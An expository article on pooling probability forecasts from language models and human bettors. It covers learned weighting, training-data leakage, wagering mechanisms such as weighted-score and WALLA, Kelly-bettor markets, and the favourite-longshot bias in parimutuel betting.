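Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, separated the questions by time. He gave 15 models questions from Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that uses play money, and told them not to search the internet. He trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 160 questions that had resolved before September 2025, then tested both on 94 that resolved later, after the training data of all 15 models ended.

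| Rule | Brier score on the 94 test questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Constant forecast of 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Simple mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Both learned rules, logistic regression and a neural network, beat every individual model, and logistic regression improved on the simple mean by 23%. But the neural network and every individual model did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, and logistic regression beat that constant by only 0.009.

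Much of the benefit came from pulling overconfident forecasts back towards the middle. The logistic regression beat the simple mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from a few questions on which the mean was badly wrong. Douven also found a much simpler formula that scored 0.243. It subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference to a probability with the logistic function, so its probabilities always fall between 0.27 and 0.73.

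The learned rules did find some real information. Given one statement that turned out true and one that turned out false, the simple mean gave the true one the higher probability 49.8% of the time, no better than chance, while the logistic regression did so 63.3% of the time. The regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights. The size of a model's weight was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy and more closely related to how much the model's errors differed from the others'.

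Douven's results also show a risk in learning weights from old questions. If a question resolved before a model's training data ended, that data may contain the answer. On the initial set of 208 questions, most of them old enough for this to happen, the average of ten large cloud models had a Brier score of 0.254 and the average of five small models had a score of 0.345, a gap of 36%. On the 94 clean questions, the gap shrank to 9%.

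The rankings also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between the two lists. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 14th to sixth. Weights learned from the first list would partly reward models for having been trained more recently. Douven's own weights have this flaw because he learned them from the 160 questions that could have leaked. He argues that the leak handicapped his learned rules, which still beat the simple mean on questions that could not have leaked.

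### Where fixed weights fall short

ForecastBench avoids leaks by collecting forecasts before the questions resolve, so a new model starts without a track record. In the study by Peng and colleagues, only 22 of the 70 forecasters belong to a group with 4,000 shared subquestions. The newest of the 22, Claude Opus 4.1, was already a year old when the paper appeared. The group that includes GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, shares only 1,069 subquestions.

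An analyst with a new model can wait for questions to resolve or test the model on old questions whose answers may be in its training data. The analyst could also start the model at an average weight and adjust it later, but this initially gives equal weight to the newest models, which are often the best. Changing a model's prompt or search tools raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

Some subjects have too few resolved questions to establish a track record. ForecastBench had only 459 subquestions on science, and no three forecasters had 1,000 in common, so Peng and colleagues could not learn separate weights for science. Establishing a track record is even harder for questions about what will happen in 20 years, because nobody can check the forecasts in time for the results to be useful.

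Weights learned on one kind of question can also be wrong for another. Peng and colleagues learned separate weights for politics and finance, this time keeping all the subquestions of a question in the same half. The weights of the best linear pairs summed to between 0.81 and 1.00 in politics, but between 0.54 and 0.82 in finance. If two models both gave a political event a 90% chance, finance weights that sum to 0.55 would produce a combined forecast of about 50%.

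Learning separate weights for each subject would fix part of this, but it leaves less data for each set of weights. The weights also wouldn't adjust when a model has unusual information about a single question. In the example of the five forecasters, the one at 0.90 might have found a document that the other four missed, but its forecast would get the same weight as if it hadn't.

One version of Cooke's model sets weights separately for each question. It multiplies an expert's calibration score by the narrowness of that expert's range on the question, so experts can raise their weight when they know more, but only if they have been well calibrated before. A betting market also combines past performance with current confidence, since forecasters who have won in the past have more money to stake. Colson and Cooke found that the question-by-question version outscored the version with fixed weights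 in 14 of 33 studies. That comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, and their test on held-out questions covered only the fixed version.

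## The case for weighting forecasts by stakes

When one forecaster finds a document that the others missed, the operator of the pool usually can't see it, because it is in that forecaster's own search results. Supporters of stake weighting therefore want each forecaster to set its own weight on each question, with a larger penalty for a bad forecast when the weight is high.

Confidence ratings also change from question to question, but forecasters can exaggerate them without penalty. Even an honest rating can mislead. Suppose four forecasters give an event a 90% chance because such events usually happen, while a fifth has read a report showing that the chances are now even. If each forecast's weight is proportional to its distance from 0.5, the fifth forecast gets no weight and the combined probability is 0.90. Equal weights would give 0.82. Luo and colleagues built a set of test questions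 around cases like this one, in which better information makes a model less certain.

Luo and colleagues prefer weights based on expected advantage over the pool, which would favour the fifth forecaster. If 0.50 is the right probability, the fifth forecaster's expected squared error is smaller than the others' by (0.90 − 0.50)² = 0.16, so it has good reason to bet. The size of a bet can be informative even with play money. In Todasco's *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models bet play money on whether other models would answer maths questions correctly, and their largest bets were right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for their smallest.

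### The weighted-score mechanism

Whether a stake is informative depends on the payout rule. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed the standard one, the weighted-score wagering mechanism. Each forecaster submits a probability pᵢ and a stake mᵢ. Once the question resolves, forecaster i gets its stake back plus or minus

mᵢ × (sᵢ − S)

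where sᵢ is its score and S is the average of all the scores, weighted by stake. A common choice of score is 1 minus the squared error, so that higher is better.

In the five-forecaster example, the stakes are 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10, and the forecaster that staked 60 gave a probability of 0.90. If the event happens, S is 0.92075 and this forecaster scores 0.99, so it gains 60 × 0.06925 = 4.155. If the event does not happen, S is 0.37075 and it scores 0.19, so it loses 10.845.

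| Forecast | Stake | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it does not | Expected gain if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 4.155 | −10.845 | 2.655 |
| 0.70 | 10 | −0.108 | 1.393 | 0.343 |
| 0.65 | 10 | −0.433 | 2.068 | 0.443 |
| 0.60 | 10 | −0.808 | 2.693 | 0.593 |
| 0.40 | 10 | −2.808 | 4.693 | 1.693 |

The large stake is profitable only if such events happen more than 72.3% of the time. If they happen 65% of the time, the forecaster loses about 1.1 units per question on average in exchange for the extra influence. That loss is small compared with the 60 units it staked, and with these rivals it could lose at most 10.845. It would lose nearly all 60 only if it were completely wrong while almost all the other money was on forecasts that were completely right.

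The gains in each outcome add up to zero, so nobody has to subsidise the pool. The last column shows that each forecaster's expected profit is still positive if its own probability is right. The probabilities can't all be right, and the bets exist only because they differ.

The mechanism also rewards honest forecasts. Forecaster i's own score appears twice in the payout, once directly and once inside the average S. Collecting the two terms, with M for the total staked, gives

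mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M) × sᵢ − (mᵢ/M) × (sum of mⱼsⱼ over the other forecasters)

A forecaster's report affects only the first term, which is a positive multiplier times its own score. Because the score is strictly proper, a forecaster maximises its expected payout by reporting the probability it believes, whatever the others report. For the forecaster at 0.90, the multiplier is 60 × 0.4 = 24. If it believes 0.90 but reports 0.99, its expected score falls by 0.09² = 0.0081 and its expected payout by 24 × 0.0081 ≈ 0.19.

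An ordinary parimutuel pool has no such guarantee. Bettors choose an outcome, and the winners share all the money in proportion to their bets. A bettor who thinks an event is 60% likely may place the same bet as one who thinks it is 90% likely, and the better side to back depends on how much money others have already put on each. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) show in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* that two changes turn a parimutuel pool into their mechanism. The first multiplies every payout by the winning side's share of the money, which removes the dependence on other people's bets. The second lets bettors submit probabilities and scores those forecasts instead of marking them right or wrong.

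The 2008 paper also proves that the mechanism treats all forecasters alike and that a forecaster's expected payout never rises when somebody else's forecast improves. It proves that the mechanism is "sybilproof" too, meaning that splitting a stake among several accounts with the same forecast doesn't change anyone's total payout. This matters for AI forecasters because twenty copies of a model that share one stake have the same combined weight as a single copy with that stake.

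The 2014 paper adds that a smooth payout rule must be the weighted-score mechanism with squared error, up to a constant that scales the payouts down, if it meets four conditions. It must treat everyone alike, be sybilproof, depend only on each player's share of the total stakes, and pay a player more on average the closer their forecast is to the true probability and the further the others' forecasts are from it.

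### Why the best stake is all or nothing

This mechanism gives a forecaster good reasons to report its true probability but much weaker reasons to choose an informative stake. Let b be the total staked by the others, and let A be the amount by which the forecaster expects to outscore their stake-weighted average. Its expected gain from a stake of m is

A × b × m/(m + b)

For the forecaster at 0.90, b is 40, and A is 0.1106 when calculated from its own probability. Its expected gain is 0.89 for a stake of 10, 2.66 for a stake of 60, and 4.15 for a stake of 600. The gain rises more slowly as the stake grows but never stops rising, so the forecaster should stake as much as the rules allow. If A is negative, each extra unit staked increases the expected loss, so the best stake is zero.

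A forecaster that expects to be slightly better than the rest therefore stakes as much as one that expects to be far better, which makes the stakes poor weights. All five forecasters in the table expect a profit, so all five would stake the maximum. If they all had the same limit, their weights would be equal and the combined probability would be 0.65. With different limits, the weights would reflect the forecasters' budgets.

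This reasoning assumes that forecasters aim only to maximize their expected gain. Lambert and colleagues think this is reasonable for small sums, but a risk-averse bettor would stop earlier. It also assumes that forecasters don't adjust their probabilities for what the others may know. One that did might expect to lose and so not bet, and if all of them reasoned this way, there might be no betting. According to a theorem by Milgrom and Stokey, perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs should not bet against each other in a zero-sum game.

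The 2014 paper has two remedies for this, both of which cost the operator money. The operator can add a fixed sum to the pot, which the forecasters share, or join as a player by staking its own money on a starting probability. With the second method, the operator loses money on average only to forecasters that are closer to the truth than its starting probability, so this method is cheaper if the starting probability is good.

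### A charge that makes stakes proportional to advantage

Luo and colleagues changed the payout to make the size of the stake meaningful. In their mechanism, which they call WALLA, forecaster i gains

mᵢ × (sᵢ − bᵢ − c × mᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the stake-weighted average score of the other forecasters, and c is a positive constant that the operator chooses. The last term is a charge of c × mᵢ², which quadruples when the stake doubles.

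The best stake follows from a line of calculus. If the forecaster expects an advantage of A = expected value of (sᵢ − bᵢ), its expected gain from a stake of m is

A × m − c × m²

The slope of this function is A − 2cm. It is zero at

m = A/(2c)

and below that stake every extra unit adds to the expected gain, while above it every extra unit reduces it. If A is zero or negative, the best stake is zero. A forecaster that expects twice the advantage should stake twice as much, and its expected gain at the best stake is A²/(4c).

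Leaving the forecaster's own score out of the comparison also makes honest reporting more robust. The original mechanism guarantees it only if forecasters learn nothing from each other's bets. Lambert and colleagues' 2014 paper gives an example with three bettors and an event with a 50% chance. The first bettor knows nothing and stakes 1 unit for fun. The third knows the outcome and stakes the maximum of 10. The second either learns that the event won't happen and stakes 10, or learns too little to bet. A large total stake is therefore a sign that the event won't happen. The first bettor's payout depends more on their report when the total is large, so their best report is 42/85, or about 49%, instead of 50%.

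Lambert and colleagues show that this bias shrinks in proportion to the number of bettors. In WALLA it disappears, because a forecaster's own score is multiplied only by its own stake. Each forecaster does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do and however it formed its beliefs.

The weak point is how a forecaster should estimate A, its expected advantage. If each of the five forecasters treats its own probability as final and its rivals' stakes are equal, A is the average squared distance between its forecast and theirs. With c = 1/2, the value Luo and colleagues use, the best stake equals A.

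| Forecast | Expected advantage and best stake | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.111 | 0.34 |
| 0.70 | 0.036 | 0.11 |
| 0.65 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.036 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.111 | 0.34 |

The forecasters at 0.90 and 0.40 stake the same amount because they are equally far from the rest, and the combined probability is again 0.65. Stakes set this way measure how far a forecaster is from the others, and they reflect knowledge only if the forecaster at 0.40 can tell that the others usually do better on such questions.

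That information has to come from experience. Under Luo and colleagues' payout rule, a forecaster can work out how much it beat the others by from its own payout alone, since

sᵢ − bᵢ = payout/mᵢ + c × mᵢ

A forecaster never needs to see the other forecasts or stakes. Each model in their experiments has a small added network that learns from this figure how much to stake, given the model's internal state when it reads the question. They report that the stakes rise with the advantage. Stake weighting therefore needs a record of resolved questions, as model weighting does, but each forecaster keeps its own record and can learn from it which kinds of question it is good at, using evidence that the operator never sees.

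Overconfidence is a problem until this learning has happened. Under the squared-error score, a forecaster that trusts its probability p expects to score 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.91 at p = 0.90 and 0.99 at p = 0.99. An overconfident model therefore overestimates its advantage and stakes too much. Luo and colleagues argue that its losses give it a reason to improve its calibration. But a model that never adjusts its stakes keeps its excessive weight for as long as its owner is willing to cover its losses.

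WALLA's other drawback is that the payouts no longer sum to zero. Without the charge, and with the original stakes of one 60 and four 10s, the forecaster at 0.90 gains 60 × (0.99 − 0.816875) = 10.39 if the event happens. The other four lose only 4.62 between them, so the operator has to pay the remaining 5.77. If the event does not happen, the operator makes 15.06. Setting c to about 0.00092 would make 60 the best stake for an expected advantage of 0.111. The charge would then bring in 3.69 and reduce the shortfall to 2.08.

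Luo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the shortfall. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. The payouts before the charge sum to at most R times the sum of the squared stakes divided by the total stake, and this is never more than R times the largest stake, m. The charge brings in at least c × m². The shortfall is therefore at most

R × m − c × m²

which reaches its highest value, R²/(4c), at m = R/(2c). With the squared-error score, R is 1, so the limit is 1/(4c), however many forecasters take part. For it to be reached, a forecaster with a stake of 1/(2c) would have to be exactly right while its rivals were exactly wrong and had almost nothing at stake.

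The operator can lower this limit by raising c. Doubling c halves every best stake, so the weights and the combined probability stay the same. It also halves the forecasters' expected gains, and so the reward for careful research.

The charge also means that WALLA is no longer sybilproof, because a forecaster can halve its total charge by splitting its stake equally between two accounts. Chen, Devanur, Pennock and Vaughan showed that when the other forecasters disagree, a participant in the original mechanism can pick a forecast that makes money whatever happens. WALLA has the same loophole. A second version closes it by comparing each forecaster's score with the score of the others' combined forecast, instead of with their average score, but a forecaster can then sometimes gain when a rival's forecast improves.

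### Markets in which winnings become weight

Both mechanisms above settle each question separately. In a betting market, forecasters can carry their winnings to the next question, so their wealth reflects their past accuracy.

In the simplest market, a Yes share pays 1 unit if the event happens and a No share pays 1 unit if it does not. If the price of a Yes share is P, a No share costs 1 − P. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assume that every bettor maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. People who follow this rule are called Kelly bettors, and in the long run their wealth almost certainly grows faster than that of similar bettors who use another rule. A Kelly bettor with probability p puts this fraction of its wealth on Yes if p is above the price:

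(p − P)/(1 − P)

If p is below the price, it puts (P − p)/P on No.

To get from the money bet to the number of shares, divide by the share price. A bettor with wealth w buys w(p − P)/(P(1 − P)) Yes shares, or w(P − p)/(P(1 − P)) No shares. The market is in balance when there are as many Yes shares as No shares, which means that w(p − P) must add up to zero over all the bettors. If the wealths add up to 1, it follows that

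P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The market price is a linear pool in which each bettor's weight is its share of the total wealth.

Suppose the five forecasters are Kelly bettors with wealths of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10. The price is then 0.775, which equals the stake-weighted linear pool.

| Forecast | Wealth before | Bet | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 33.33 on Yes | 69.68 | 26.67 |
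| 0.70 | 10 | 0.97 on No | 9.03 | 13.33 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 1.61 on No | 8.39 | 15.56 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 2.26 on No | 7.74 | 17.78 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 4.84 on No | 5.16 | 26.67 |

The bets total 43.01, of which 33.33, or 77.5%, is on Yes. The price therefore equals the share of the money bet on Yes, which is the implied probability in a parimutuel pool.

Each bettor's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ/P if the event happens and by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − P) if it does not. For the forecaster at 0.90, these factors are 0.90/0.775 = 1.16 and 0.10/0.225 = 0.44. This change in wealth follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If a bettor's share of the wealth is the prior probability that its forecasts are the correct ones, its new share is the posterior probability.

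If the five gave the same forecasts on the next question, the price would be 0.81 after a Yes and 0.65 after a No. With a single miss, the leading forecaster loses 33.33, about three times what it would have lost under the weighted-score mechanism, and its weight falls from 60% to 27%. A market thus reduces the weight of an overconfident forecaster even if it never changes its behaviour.

Beygelzimer and colleagues use this rule to prove that the market can't do much worse than its best member. Let L be the market's total log loss (the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better) and Lᵢ that of bettor i, over any number of questions. Bettor i's share of the wealth at the end is its starting share wᵢ times e^(L − Lᵢ). A share cannot exceed 1, so

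L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

If ten bettors start out equal, the market's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln 10 = 2.3, however many questions they answer. For 274 bettors, as many as entered the summer Metaculus tournament, the limit is 5.6. Spread over 1,000 questions, that is at most 0.56 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes and needs no separate training set.

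It only compares the market with the best single forecaster, however, and a good average can beat every forecaster in it. A market of Kelly bettors gradually loses the benefit of averaging as wealth moves to one of them. Differences in wealth can also reflect luck rather than skill. Suppose the log scores of two equally good forecasters typically differ by 0.3 on a question, in a random direction. After 100 questions, the gap between their totals is typically about 3, and the luckier one has about e³ ≈ 20 times the other's wealth.

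The argument that opened this section also has a problem. A bettor's wealth is fixed before anyone reads the question, so a market of Kelly bettors uses the same kind of weights as model weighting, except that it updates them after every question. The forecaster with the special document therefore has no more influence on the question where that document helps than on any other.

Bettors can change this by betting less when they know less. Many people who use the Kelly rule bet only a fraction λ of the amount it recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as moving one's probability p towards the market price P, to λp + (1 − λ)P, and then betting the full amount. The price then becomes an average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth times λ. If the five forecasters are equally wealthy, and the one at 0.90 has the document and bets the full amount while the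 others bet a quarter of theirs, that forecaster's weight is 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.5. The price is 0.74, compared with 0.65 if everyone had bet the full amount.

A forecaster could base λ on how much evidence it has. If its forecast rests on t observations and it thinks the market price rests on t′, the right λ is t/(t + t′). It could also learn λ from its results, raising it after beating the market and lowering it after losing. Beygelzimer and colleagues think bettors should usually give the market price a lot of weight. They cite an online contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of the forecasts did better than 99.7% of the participants.

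Smaller bets also slow the transfer of wealth. In one simulation, 100 Kelly bettors with randomly chosen probabilities bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price followed the observed frequency almost exactly, although each bettor's probability stayed fixed. When the bettors staked only a fifth of the full Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price kept fluctuating. The price then behaved like a frequency in which each past outcome counted 4% less with every further round, a memory of roughly 25 rounds. This discounting is a drawback when the true probability is constant, but it may help with AI forecasters, whose owners often replace the underlying model.

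*Far from the madding crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2019) studies the long-run behavior of markets like this theoretically. The price generally does not converge to the true probability, and it is sometimes further from it than some surviving bettors' beliefs. But if more than one bettor survives, the average price over time is closer to the true probability than any single bettor's belief, so smaller bets preserve some of the benefit of averaging.

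Getting honest reports while also learning weights is harder than doing either alone. Luo and colleagues show that the weighted-score mechanism updates budgets exactly as the Kelly market does if each forecaster stakes its whole budget every time and its score is the probability it gave the actual outcome divided by the pool's probability. That score is not proper, so a forecaster could gain by misreporting. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, take the weights for each question from the payouts of a truthful wagering mechanism. On data from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, their rules did about as well as standard methods that forecasters can manipulate. But their guarantee is weaker, because it lets the gap behind the best forecaster grow with the square root of the number of questions. *On the price of exact truthfulness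 in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) finds that, within a common class of rules that update weights after each question, the only truthful rules are equivalent to wagering mechanisms whose total payouts equal the total stakes.

How closely the price matches the average belief also depends on how the bettors treat risk. If their aversion to losing a given sum does not change with their wealth, the market produces a weighted geometric average of their beliefs, which for a yes-or-no question is the log-odds pool. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, set out conditions under which the price equals the mean belief. They were replying to the economist Charles Manski, who had argued in 2004 that little theory supported reading market prices as probabilities.

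## The case against stakes from parimutuel betting

Joseph Oller invented parimutuel betting in 1867 (Freeman and Pennock 2018, *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*), and racegoers have in effect weighted forecasts by stakes ever since. More than 70 years of evidence shows that the probabilities implied by these betting pools have a persistent error, the longshot bias. Critics of stake weighting can also point to a theoretical result that a betting pool does not average its members' beliefs, even when all of them bet rationally.

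### From money to probabilities

Suppose bettors put 10,000 units on a race with three horses and the operator keeps 20%. The people who backed the winner share the other 8,000 in proportion to their bets.

| Horse | Money bet | Payout per unit bet | 1/payout | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 1.33 | 0.750 | 0.60 |
| B | 3,000 | 2.67 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| C | 1,000 | 8.00 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

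The reciprocals of the payouts add up to 1.25 because of the operator's cut. Dividing each by 1.25 gives probabilities that add up to 1, and each probability is the horse's share of the money. The pool is therefore accurate only if every horse's share equals its chance of winning. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, remarks that it would be something of a coincidence if the two matched.

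If they do match, every bet has the same expected return, here 0.80 per unit. If the true chances are 65%, 28% and 7% instead, a unit bet on A returns 0.87 on average, a unit on B returns 0.75 and a unit on C returns 0.56. Researchers can therefore detect miscalibration by comparing returns. For horses with a share s of the money that win with frequency q, and an operator's cut of t,

average return = (1 − t) × q/s

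A return above 1 − t means that bettors underrated those horses, and a return below it means that they overrated them.

### The racetrack record

The psychologist Richard Griffith first documented the bias in 1949 in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, which grouped the horses in 1,386 races run in 1947 by their odds. If the odds for a group are right, the number of winners multiplied by the payout, with the track's cut of about 13% added back, equals the number of horses in the group. The product was too high for horses with short odds, which won more often than the betting implied, and too low for horses with long odds. The error changed direction at a probability of about 0.16. Griffith repeated the count for August 1934, when he assumed that bettors had much less money, and found the crossover at 0.18.

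*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses far more data, covering 5.6 million starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001 (a start is one horse in one race). At odds of 100/1, a winning bet of one unit makes a profit of 100 units.

| Bet | Average return |
|---|---|
| The favourite in every race | −5.5% |
| Horses between 4/1 and 9/1 | about −18% |
| Horses picked at random | −23% |
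| Horses at 100/1 or longer | about −61% |

Losses barely change across the middle of the odds range, then grow steeply at the longest odds. No simple strategy made a profit, not even backing extreme favourites. Picking horses at random loses more than the track's cut because it puts as much money on each longshot as on each favourite.

These returns imply errors in the pool's probabilities. Suppose the track keeps 18%. A horse at 100/1 then has 0.81% of the money, and a return of −61% means that it wins only 0.39% of the time, less than half as often as the pool implies. A favourite with 40% of the money and a return of −5.5% wins about 46% of the time. The longshot's error is larger as a ratio, but the favourite's is six percentage points and the longshot's is less than half a point, so the favourite's adds about 200 times as much to the Brier score. Underrated favourites are therefore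 the more serious problem for somebody who wants good probabilities.

The pattern is also stable. Snowberg and Wolfers plotted their returns alongside those from five earlier studies, the earliest by Griffith, and found much the same curve. They found the pattern again in 2.7 million Australian starts and 380,000 British ones. Bookmakers set the odds in Britain, so the bias does not depend on the parimutuel payout rule alone.

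### Risk preference or misjudged probability

Economists have two main kinds of explanation for why people bet too much on longshots. Bettors may know that longshots are bad value and back them anyway because they enjoy the risk, or they may misjudge probabilities, treating a tiny chance as a moderate one.

Results for bets on the winner can't separate these theories. Let p be a horse's chance of winning at odds of O/1. In the risk theory, bettors attach a value U(O) to winning at those odds, and betting settles where

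p × U(O) = 1

In the misjudgment theory, bettors care only about money but act as though the chance were π(p), and betting settles where

π(p) × (O + 1) = 1

Each theory has a curve, U or π, that researchers can bend until it fits the returns at all odds perfectly.

Snowberg and Wolfers distinguished between the theories using more complicated bets. An exacta is a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. Suppose the odds are 4/1 on horse A to win, and 6/1 on horse B to finish second if A wins. If bettors misjudge each step separately, the exacta pays 5 × 7 = 35 units per unit bet, or odds of 34/1. If they enjoy risk, they will accept a lower payout on such a long shot. Snowberg and Wolfers fitted U and π to the bets on winners, then used each to predict the payouts on exactas, quinellas (the first two horses in either order) and trifectas (the first three in order).

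| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, risk theory | Average error, misjudgment theory | Misjudgment theory closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misjudgment theory did better on all three. Nobody can observe the odds of B finishing second after A has won, so the researchers estimated them in two ways, and both ranked the theories the same way. They also used exacta and quinella payouts together to predict which of the top two horses had finished first. In 60,288 races, the results were positively related to the misjudgment theory's predictions (coefficient 0.63) and negatively related to the risk theory's (−0.59).

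The better theory of the longshot bias, that bettors misjudge small probabilities, is still rough and misses exacta payouts by 28% on average. But most recent research also attributes the bias to this misjudgment, according to *The Longshot Bias Is a Context Effect*. This matters because AI forecasters need not share a bias that comes from human misjudgment.

### Tracks without the bias

Any general explanation of the bias also has to fit the places where it is missing. Busche and Hall (1988), in *An Exception to the Risk Preference Anomaly*, found no sign of it in 2,653 Hong Kong races, and Busche later found none in another 2,690 races there or in 1,738 in Japan. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) cites a 1995 study that found no bias at a Texas track. It also finds that the size of the bias varies between American tracks and is related to the accuracy of the odds that each track's own forecaster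 publishes before betting opens. A taste for risk or a quirk of perception can't easily explain these differences unless it varies a lot from place to place.

*Information and Attitudes to Risk at the Track* (Schnytzer and Westreich, 2011) argues that Snowberg and Wolfers's model does not allow for markets with no longshot bias or a reverse one, such as Hong Kong's or one large Australian market. *Painful Regret and Elation at the Track*, by Schnytzer and Luppi, finds that Hong Kong bettors do have another psychological bias, a strong aversion to losses, and suggests that the longshot bias may instead come from differences in information.

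Busche and Hall note that Hong Kong's betting volume per race was much larger than North America's. A larger pool gives skilled bettors more reason to back underrated horses, which would reduce the bias. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the bias exists in Japan despite annual betting of more than 2.8 trillion yen (about $19 billion). In *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025) found that longshots returned less than favourites in the Japan Racing Association's races from 2004 to 2023, about 3,400 a year. The absence of a bias in 1,738 earlier Japanese races may have been due to chance, or Japanese betting may have changed.

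In the Japanese data, the final odds also don't fully reflect the information in late bets. About a quarter of the money arrives more than 20 minutes before the start, and nearly half arrives in the last five minutes. Hanyu and colleagues found that, among horses with the same final odds, those whose odds had shortened in the last five minutes returned more than those whose odds had lengthened. Earlier movements made no difference. Once the researchers accounted for the late movements, the longshot bias became much weaker. They think that informed bettors wait until the end to avoid giving away what they know, which leaves the other bettors no time to react.

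### Why a pool is not an average

Pools can also be biased even when no bettor enjoys risk or misjudges anything. Take a yes-or-no event and an operator who takes no cut, and let P be the share of the money bet on Yes. A unit bet on Yes pays 1/P if the event happens, so a forecaster who gives the event probability p expects a return of p/P. A unit bet on No has an expected return of (1 − p)/(1 − P). Yes has the higher expected return when p is above P, and No does when p is below it, so a risk-neutral forecaster, who cares only about expected winnings, puts its whole stake on the better side.

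Betting settles when nobody wants to switch sides, which means that

P = the share of the money held by forecasters whose p is above P

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved in 1959 that a pool with any number of horses has exactly one such set of prices. Mukhtar Ali wrote down the two-horse version in 1977, and Manski derived it independently for prediction markets in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005).

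Suppose the five forecasters from the earlier example, at 0.90, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.40, have 20 units each. At a price of 0.60, the first three back Yes with 60 of the 100 units, and the last backs No. The forecaster at 0.60 expects the same return from either side, but the share of units on Yes equals the price only if it backs No. If it moved to Yes, the price would rise to 0.80, and No would become the better bet for everyone except the forecaster at 0.90.

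If the forecaster at 0.90 instead has a stake of 60 and the others have 10 each, the price settles at 0.70. The forecasters at 0.90 and 0.70 bet on Yes, and the others bet their combined 30 units on No.

| Money | Average forecast, weighted by money | Pool price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 each | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.775 | 0.70 |

The price differs from the average because it depends on which side of the price each forecast falls, not on how far away it is. If each forecaster has 20 units, the one at 0.90 could move to 0.99 or 0.61 without changing the price. If the forecaster at 0.40 moved to 0.05, the average would fall to 0.58 and the price would stay at 0.60. Freeman and Pennock note that Eisenberg and Gale had already seen this as a defect, since some bettors' opinions may have no effect on the odds.

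Manski worked out how much the price reveals about the average belief. A share P of the money belongs to people with beliefs between P and 1, and the rest to people with beliefs between 0 and P. The average is highest if the first group is certain of Yes and the second group is just below P, which gives P × 1 + (1 − P) × P. It is lowest if the first group is just above P and the second is certain of No, which gives P × P. The average belief, weighted by money, therefore lies between

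P² and 2P − P²

For a price of 0.60, the limits are 0.36 and 0.84. An earlier version of the paper, Manski (2004), applied them to a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by June 2003. The contract traded at 0.75 in October 2002, so the traders' average belief could have been anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.94.

The limits are P(1 − P) above and below the price, so they are closest together when the price is near 0 or 1. Manski calls such prices very informative, which is true in percentage points. But at a price of 0.05 the average belief could be anywhere between 0.25% and 9.75%, and that difference matters a great deal to anyone forecasting rare events.

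It does not help either if the forecasters learn from the price. Manski shows that the price stays the same if everyone moves part of the way towards it, since nobody changes sides. If the price is 0.60, a forecaster that starts at 0.90 and moves almost all the way to the price still bets its whole stake on Yes. A Kelly bettor that moves towards the price, by contrast, bets less and so has less weight.

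### Which way the error goes

Manski's limits allow the price to be too high or too low, but under plausible assumptions it is usually too close to one half. Whelan, following Ali, gives a simple case. Let q be the true chance of an event, and let the bettors' beliefs be spread evenly from q − σ to q + σ, so that their average is exactly right. The share of bettors with beliefs above P is (q + σ − P)/(2σ). Setting this equal to P gives

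P = (q + σ)/(1 + 2σ)

and therefore

P − 0.5 = (q − 0.5)/(1 + 2σ)

When bettors' beliefs are spread ten points either side of the true probability, an event with a 90% chance gets only 83% of the money, and one with a 10% chance gets 17%. This longshot bias arises even though every bettor acts sensibly on its own belief. A simple average of the bettors' probabilities would have no error.

The operator's cut leaves these shares unchanged but keeps people with moderate views out of the pool. With a 5% cut and beliefs spread five points either side of the truth, only about 47% of potential bettors expect to make money, so the rest don't bet.

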